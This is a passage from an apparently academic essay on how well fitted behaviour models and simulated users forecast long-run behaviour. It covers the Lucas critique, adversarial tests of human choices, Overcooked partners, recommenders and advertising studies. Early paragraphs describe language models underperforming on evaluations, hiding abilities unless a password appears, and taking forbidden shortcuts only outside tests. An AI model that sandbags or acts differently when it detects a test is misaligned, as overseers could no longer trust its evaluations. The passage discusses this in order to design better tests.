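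An agent can also change faster than a person. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that two strong versions of the chess engine Leela chose the same move in only 62 per cent of positions, so an exact copy of one would mispredict the other's next move more than a third of the time. An update to an AI agent may change its behaviour more or less than this, but whoever models the agent should record its version and repeat the long runs after each update. New records of an agent's behaviour are quick to collect, whereas a study of people may take months.

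A more serious problem is that an agent may behave differently when it detects a test. Jiao and colleagues cite experiments in which language models underperformed on evaluations because of their prompts or training, and others in which models hid an ability unless the input contained a password. If none of the recorded runs include the password, a behaviour model can predict them all perfectly and still mispredict every run that does include it.

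Reruns don't solve this problem, because a rerun is also a test. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 2 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test environment. If it recognises all of 1,000 reruns as tests, it will take no shortcuts in them, and a behaviour model that never takes one will look exactly right. The researcher therefore also needs records from real use, and can train a classifier to tell them apart from reruns of similar tasks. If the classifier succeeds, the difference may lie in the tasks or in the agent's behaviour, and the researcher has to find out which before using reruns to forecast its behaviour in real use.

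## What happens when conditions change

The last premise of the argument for long simulations is that conditions stay as they were when researchers collected the records. An AI agent that takes forbidden shortcuts only outside tests breaks this premise. This is one form of distribution shift, in which the conditions where researchers use a model differ from those where they fit it. Distribution shift can also break the previous premise, that the records cover the histories the simulation will reach.

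### Five kinds of shift

A simulation can face several kinds of shift at once.

| Shift | Example with slot machines |
|---|---|
| New task | The odds swap every 20 rounds instead of once |
| New partner or policy | An operator sets the payouts in response to the player's choices |
| New population | The records come from students, and the simulation is of pensioners |
| Later times | The simulation runs to round 5,000, and the records stop at round 100 |
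| Drift of the simulation itself | A simulated player stays on the poor machine for forty rounds, which no real player did |

A shift can change which histories occur, how people react to them, or both. Let $d(h)$ be the share of steps on which the history is $h$ when the model is in use. The model's average excess log loss is then

$$\sum_h d(h)\, D\big(p(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid h)\big)$$

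where $p$ gives the real person's probabilities for the next action and $q$ gives the model's.

If only $d$ changes, a model that is correct after every history stays correct. But fitted models are usually most accurate after common histories. Suppose the excess is 0.005 nats after ordinary histories and 0.5 nats after long losing streaks. If losing streaks make up 1 per cent of the records, the average excess is 0.01 nats. In a harsher game where they make up 40 per cent of the histories, the average rises to 0.2 nats, although neither the people nor the model has changed.

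If $p$ changes, the old records can't show the change. $p$ often changes in a new population, which may partly explain why simulated success rates in customer service were further from the real ones for speakers of some dialects. It can also change over time, as people get tired or learn to distrust a system.

Any free-running simulation can drift even when nothing outside it changes, so this drift can add to any other shift. A new partner can make the drift worse by reacting to the simulated player's mistakes, because the next history then contains both the mistakes and the reactions.

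### The Lucas critique

Economists argued about the step from short forecasts to long simulations fifty years ago. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), describes how they used models of the following form to compare policies:

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ contains policy variables such as taxes, $\theta$ contains the fitted numbers and $\varepsilon$ is a random shock. Economists estimated $\theta$ from past data and then simulated the equation under different future policies. If $\theta$ is fixed, accurate short-term forecasts imply reliable long-term simulations.

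Lucas argued that a new policy changes $\theta$. The numbers in $\theta$ summarise how people decide what to buy, produce and charge. Those decisions depend on what people expect to happen, and a new policy changes what they should expect. He concluded that the qualities that make a model good at short-term forecasting are "unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation".

One of his examples concerns inflation. Suppliers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected:

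$$\text{output} = \text{trend} + b \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

Suppose inflation has varied randomly around 2 per cent for years, everyone expects 2 per cent, and $b$ is 0.5. An economist who fits output to inflation will find a stable relationship in which each extra point of inflation raises output by half a per cent. If the government then raises inflation to 5 per cent permanently, the fitted model predicts that output will stay 1.5 per cent above trend. In Lucas's model, people come to expect 5 per cent and output returns to trend. The fitted slope may also change, because $b$ gets smaller when the general price level becomes more erratic.

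This problem is more troubling than a model copying past choices, because no test on the old records could reveal it. Reversing the rewards or running the model freely can expose copying. The economist's equation would pass both one-step and free-running tests under the old policy, because it is exactly right under that policy.

Simulated users may keep habits that real users would change. Suppose the records come from an assistant that gets 10 per cent of its answers wrong, and its users check one answer in five. A simulator fitted to these records may still check one answer in five when developers test an assistant that gets 1 per cent wrong. Real users would probably check less often after a few months, and would then miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

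Lucas also noted that forecasters made little use of data from before 1947, refitted their equations often, and adjusted them whenever recent forecasts had all erred in the same direction. These habits make sense if $\theta$ drifts slowly. But if it drifts as a random walk, forecasts for the next quarter can be accurate even though the variance of the long-run results is infinite. A company that refits its user simulator every month and gets good one-step scores each time may have the same problem with its long-run results.

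### Modelling what stays the same

Lucas did not conclude that nobody can forecast the effects of a policy. He proposed describing the policy itself as a rule with parameters $\lambda$, and estimating how behaviour depends on them:

$$x_t = G(y_t, \lambda, \eta_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is a random disturbance to the policy. For the simulated users, $\lambda$ would include the assistant's error rate, and the developer would estimate how the rate of checking changes with that error rate. This requires records from several assistants with different error rates, and users who know roughly how reliable each assistant is. Lucas thought that people's reactions to unannounced policy changes were unpredictable, and that policymakers who want to forecast those reactions must tell people about the changes.

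A related reply is to build models from causes that the policy does not alter. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) reports Lucas's conclusion that only models based on tastes, technology and resource constraints could reliably guide policy, but disputes that such models escape the critique. In the slot-machine task, the learning rate is a more natural candidate for a stable cause than the probability of repeating the last choice. But a parameter can have a psychological name without being stable. Yechiam and Busemeyer fitted delta-rule parameters to the same people in different games and found at most weak correlations between games.

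One can also keep an existing model and replace only the part that describes expectations. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* does this with two models of the American economy to simulate different rates of money growth. The method assumes that people form their expectations rationally, which is doubtful, like the assumption it replaces.

Some economists defend relying on old regularities when changes are small. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) accepts that its method is open to the Lucas critique, but cites an argument by Leeper, Sims and Zha that the public may take a long time to notice a modest change. Lucas had already called this hope "both false and misleading". An income-tax surcharge known to be temporary changes people's spending habits at once, and slow changes still matter to anyone who cares about the long run. Both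 sides may be right about different horizons. A simulation of next week's use after a minor update to an assistant can probably rely on old habits, but over a two-year simulation users have plenty of time to notice the change.

Language models have revived the hope that simulated people could adapt by themselves. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) argue in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* that hand-written rules may fail under new policies, but agents based on language models can adjust. They compared language models and small, fast decision models with people in a household survey, several economic games and a field experiment on job choice.

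In the field experiment, applicants for a call-centre job chose between a standard job and a more flexible one at different wages. As the wage gap changed, the best decision models shifted their choices gradually, as people did, while the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other. The survey asked households how they would react to an unexpected change in earnings. Most of the language models were further from the human answers than a model that gave every answer the same probability.

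These comparisons are useful because they test responses to a stated change. But they cover only one decision at a time, so they do not show whether simulated people would adjust over months as real people do. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) notes that most earlier work using language models to simulate people is not calibrated against observational data. Without calibration, an agent may respond to a policy change but by the wrong amount.

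### An adversary trained on a model of people

A demanding way to test a behaviour model is to find conditions in which it predicts unusual behaviour and then try those conditions on people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) automated this search in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They fitted a small recurrent network to people's choices in an ordinary version of a task. They then used hundreds of thousands of steps of reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer the network towards a target behaviour. Finally, they tested the adversary on new volunteers.

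In one task, people chose between two squares for 100 rounds, and before each choice the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square while trying to make people prefer one of them, the target. It mainly did this by rewarding the target until the player settled on it, then assigning rewards to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, and so unlikely to see them.

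In a second task, people had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. The adversary chose the order of the symbols to cause as many mistakes as possible. In a third, people decided over ten rounds how much money to entrust to the adversary. The money tripled on the way, and the adversary decided how much to return. One adversary tried to earn as much as possible, and another tried to make the final earnings equal.

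| Task | People in the records | People tested | Result with people | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% chose the target square | 76.4% in simulation, 50% without any bias |
| Holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors | 9.5 errors with a random order |
| Trust, highest earnings | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more than a random partner | Slightly better in simulation |
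| Trust, equal earnings | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with a random partner | Slightly better in simulation |

The percentages for the squares are average shares of choices. The simulation predicted a bias of 26.4 percentage points, and people showed a bias of 20 points, about three quarters of the predicted effect. That is a good result for a model that was never trained on rewards arranged this way.

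The adversary had also learned something specific to people. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against a network fitted to 1,000 artificial players who followed a simple learning rule. That adversary transferred almost perfectly, achieving a bias of 73.8 per cent against the network and 73.4 per cent against the artificial players themselves. But when the adversary designed for people was used on a model of the artificial players, the share of target choices was only 55.2 per cent. The two adversaries' tactics would not have differed so much if the model of people had only learned to repeat rewarded choices.

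The remaining gap between people and the simulation could come from differences between the volunteers in the two data sets, as Dezfouli and colleagues suggest. Another likely cause is the adversary's search. It looks for whatever changes the model's behaviour, and some of what it finds will be mistakes in the model rather than weaknesses in people. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that the adversary may push the model into situations missing from the records, and they kept their networks small partly for this reason. The same problem arose in 2026 when UserLM-2.0 learned to fool a fixed classifier. When developers optimise a policy against a behaviour model, the results are therefore likely to look better than they would with people.

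The test with squares was also easier than a long free-running forecast because the network received each person's real choices as they made them, and the adversary used the network's updated state to choose the next rewards. In the task that required people to hold back a response, the adversary received no responses and had to rely on typical behaviour. It caused only 2.2 extra errors in 350 trials, although Dezfouli and colleagues note that such a simple task leaves little room for a larger effect.

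### Simulated partners in a kitchen

Training a helper on simulated people raises the same problem, but the helper succeeds only if it also works well with real people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. They share a score, so a misunderstanding can lower it for both.

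For each of five kitchens, the researchers collected about 16 two-person games and used behaviour cloning to fit a behaviour model to each half of the records. They trained an AI cook with one model and used the other as a stand-in for a person when testing the cook. For comparison, they trained other AI cooks only with copies of themselves or with a varied group of AI partners.

The behaviour models had a problem similar to the dead key. Two simulated cooks would sometimes keep walking into each other without moving, so the researchers added a rule that makes a cook take a random action after three steps in the same position. With this rule, most of the models, each paired with a copy of itself for 400 steps, scored about as well as an average person in three kitchens but much worse in the other two.

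In simulation, the AI cook trained with a model of people clearly did better with the stand-in than the cooks trained only with AI partners. When the researchers tested the cooks with 60 people, the one trained with the model did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation.

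Carroll and colleagues suggest that the advantage shrank because people adapt. In one kitchen, AI cooks trained with copies of themselves always carried the soup along the same route, even if someone stood in the way. People learned to keep clear, but the behaviour models could not learn during a game. The simulation therefore underestimated how well people would work with an inflexible partner. A developer who simulates users may likewise underestimate an assistant that is awkward at first but easy to get used to.

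A model's small errors also matter more to an agent that relies on it heavily. The researchers built a planner that chose near-optimal moves for a partner who behaved exactly like the first model. When they paired it with the second model, the two got stuck in loops, even though both models had learned from games in the same kitchen.

Training with a noisy partner might have helped the AI cook by exposing it to more situations, whether or not the partner resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because training with a varied group of AI partners had not helped. However, Jiang and colleagues recently found that training with crash-prone simulated drivers can produce good policies, which makes the explanation harder to dismiss. The kitchen experiment is therefore stronger evidence for using behaviour models as training partners than for using them to forecast how people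 will play.

Later researchers have disagreed on whether simulated cooks are good enough for testing. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested its AI cooks with 25 people, on the grounds that humans adapt to their partners in unpredictable ways. *BCR-DRL* (2024) used the behaviour models from 2019 instead of people. *CooT* (2025) tested with people again, and each person played with seven agents in each of three kitchens. When each person plays with several partners, researchers can compare the partners without differences between people distorting the result, as long as they vary the order of the partners or account for the effect of practice.

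### Recommenders that change their users

A recommender system may change its users' preferences as well as learn them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict such changes before a new recommender reaches the public. Their model takes the items a user has seen and chosen, estimates the user's current preferences and predicts the next choice. To simulate a new recommender, they have the recommender select the next items and sample the user's choice from the model. They then add the items and the choice to the history and repeat.

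Nobody can observe people's true preferences, so the researchers tested the method on artificial users. These users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy, as in an economic theory published in 2021. The training data contained 7,500 ten-step histories, collected under a mixture of recommenders.

The model's one-step predictions were almost as good as exact calculations using the artificial users' true rules. The model also forecast how preferences would develop under a recommender that picked items at random, though it had no training data for that recommender. The forecast for 1,000 users looked much like the true result.

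A harder test used recommenders trained to maximise engagement over a whole run. Some were penalised for moving users away from their original preferences, or from the preferences they would have developed if shown random items. The score below combines engagement with these two measures of preference change, and higher is better.

| Recommender | Trained on | True score | Score in the simulation |
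|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | Artificial users | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| Engagement only | Learned model of them | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| With penalty | Artificial users | 16.1 | 14.9 |
| With penalty | Learned model of them | 15.5 | 15.2 |

The simulation correctly ranked both penalised recommenders above both unpenalised ones, so it could have led a developer to choose the right kind. But it reversed the order of the two penalised ones, whose true scores were close, and understated the difference between the two kinds by more than a third. It also greatly overrated the recommenders that moved users furthest from their original preferences. The largest error, 3.8 points, was for the recommender a developer most needed to be warned about, which had trained on the model and could exploit its mistakes.

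Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real users probably change in more complicated ways, and that their method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The experiment shows that one can learn how preferences change from records if users are simple enough and the records include varied recommenders. It provides no direct evidence about real people or about runs much longer than ten steps.

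### Months of advertisements

Advertising provides evidence on how real users behave over longer periods. Companies usually test a change by showing it to a random group for a few days or weeks and comparing that group with other users. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold et al., 2015) found that the short-term effect does not always predict the effect after users have changed their behaviour. Users who see poor advertisements learn to ignore them, and users who see good ones become more willing to click.

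Measuring this is difficult because a group's clicks depend both on the advertisements it sees now and on what it has learned from earlier ones. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two solutions that Google used. Researchers can show both groups the same advertisements after the test, so any remaining difference must come from their earlier experience. They can also draw a fresh group every day from people who normally see the old version and show it the new version for that day only. Comparing this group with the long-term group while the test is still running shows what the long-term group has learned.

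The studies usually lasted about three months. For ten changes to Google's search advertisements, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve close to

$$U(t) = U_\infty\,(1 - e^{-t/\tau})$$

where $U_\infty$ is the final change and $\tau$ determines how quickly users learn. A single learning speed fitted all ten changes reasonably well.

A short test can mislead. Suppose a company shows more advertisements and immediately gets 10 per cent more clicks, but users' willingness to click eventually falls by 12 per cent, with $\tau = 60$ days.

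| Time since the change | Fall in willingness to click | Change in total clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.3% | +8.5% |
| 2 weeks | 2.5% | +7.3% |
| 90 days | 9.3% | −0.3% |
| Long run | 12% | −3.2% |

A behaviour model fitted to the first week would miss most of this change, and one-step scores would hardly reveal the mistake, even on later data. If the probability of a click falls from 5 to 4.4 per cent and the model still predicts 5, its log loss is only about 0.0004 nats per advertisement higher than if it predicted 4.4. But the error in the prediction is large enough to make a loss look like a gain.

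Based on its own measurements, Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business. They also built a model that predicts the long-run change from the quality of the advertisements people see. It worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the advertising system, but the effects of changes to the page design were much harder to predict. Like the surrogate index, this model skips the individual steps, so it can't produce a simulated user for other tests.

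Other companies have run similar experiments. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) studied how members' behaviour develops when the number of ads varies. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) used a group of users that Facebook had kept out of its experiments, because people can take a long time to adjust. Groups like these would be valuable for testing simulated users of AI assistants. A company could fit a simulator to everyone's first month of data, then compare its forecasts for later months with how the groups actually diverge.

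### Prediction and simulation, old and new conditions

Two kinds of test and two kinds of conditions give four combinations. The table below has a column for each combination and a row for each study or group of similar studies. It includes only studies that cover at least two combinations. A dash marks an empty cell.

| Study | One-step, same conditions | One-step, changed conditions | Free-running, same conditions | Free-running, changed conditions |
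|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues, 2008 | Eight models fitted | Decay rule best | – | Delta rule best |
| Yechiam and Ert | Decay rule best | – | Delta rule with penalty best | Delta rule with penalty best |
| Yechiam and Busemeyer | Decay rule better in games with gains | Delta rule better with the most useful parameters | – | – |
| Yechiam and Rakow | Flexible weight on missed payoffs best | Equal weight best, but not significantly | – | – |
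| Binz and colleagues | Centaur best | Centaur best | Centaur's averages close to people's | – |
| Oh and Gobet | Models close together | Models further apart | – | – |
| Namazova and colleagues | Centaur level with a simple model | Centaur worse | Centaur lacks a key effect | Centaur worse |
| Hou, on Minitaur | Slightly behind a simple model | Far behind | Slightly behind | Far behind |
| Carroll and colleagues, 2019 | – | Fairly good on average | Good in three of five kitchens | Useful for training, but benefit overstated |
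| Carroll and colleagues, 2022 (artificial users) | Nearly the best possible | – | – | Penalised recommenders rightly ahead, difference understated |
| Worthy, Haines, Ligneul, Yang and Dezfouli (2019), each with colleagues or alone | Preferred model best or level | – | Preferred model best or a good compromise | – |
| Steingroever (2014), Ahn (2014), Arribas, Codevilla (2018) and Zhang, each with colleagues; *Towards learning-based planning*; the Maia studies | Good scores for some models | – | Some of those models do poorly | – |

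Dezfouli's adversary experiment is missing because its main results concern only simulation under changed conditions. The advertising studies are also missing because they measured people directly rather than running a behaviour model step by step.

Only the studies by Namazova and colleagues and by Hou test both prediction and simulation on a familiar task, the horizon task, and a new one, card sorting. In Hou's study, Minitaur's log loss on the horizon task was 0.009 nats higher than that of a simple model fitted to people, and it chose the better machine 3 percentage points less often. In card sorting, the differences were 0.50 nats and 21 percentage points. The gap between prediction and simulation closed only because Minitaur did badly at both on the new task. Card sorting may also be harder to describe in words than slot machines, so unfamiliarity is not the only possible cause.

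In the gambling study by Ahn and colleagues, the gap between prediction and simulation remained in a new task, where different learning rules predicted best over short and long ranges. The kitchen experiment suggests that the gap can widen. The behaviour models predicted the next moves of people with AI partners fairly well on average, but the simulations exaggerated the benefit of training with such a model. The widening is an interpretation, because the researchers did not measure prediction and simulation on a common scale. A new task may often make one-step prediction worse too, whereas with a new partner, one-step prediction can still look good while people slowly adapt.

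Some evidence suggests that success in a familiar simulation carries over when conditions change. In Yechiam and Ert's study, the delta rule with a penalty for copying produced the most realistic simulations both in the original condition and with different average payoffs. The other two rules swapped places between conditions only when there were losses. In the kitchens, AI cooks trained with a behaviour model did well with people mainly where that model had scored like a person when playing with itself. Carroll and colleagues describe the models for the other two kitchens as very poor.

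These results cover only three learning rules and five kitchens, and the payoffs changed only mildly. Lucas's inflation example also shows that a simulator can be perfect under the old policy and still fail under a new one. Failure in familiar conditions is therefore a good reason to reject a simulator for new conditions, but a pass is much weaker evidence in its favour.

A developer with records from several assistants can test how well a simulator handles a new one. For example, the developer could fit the simulator to users of nine assistants, let it run freely with a tenth, and compare the runs with those of the tenth assistant's real users. This applies Busemeyer and Wang's generalisation criterion to whole runs. If the tenth assistant is a minor update of one of the others, however, the test hardly changes the conditions. Hohnhold and colleagues met this problem when several of their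 few long-term studies tested similar changes. They recommend keeping similar cases together when dividing the data, because cross-validation can otherwise seriously overstate the accuracy of predictions.
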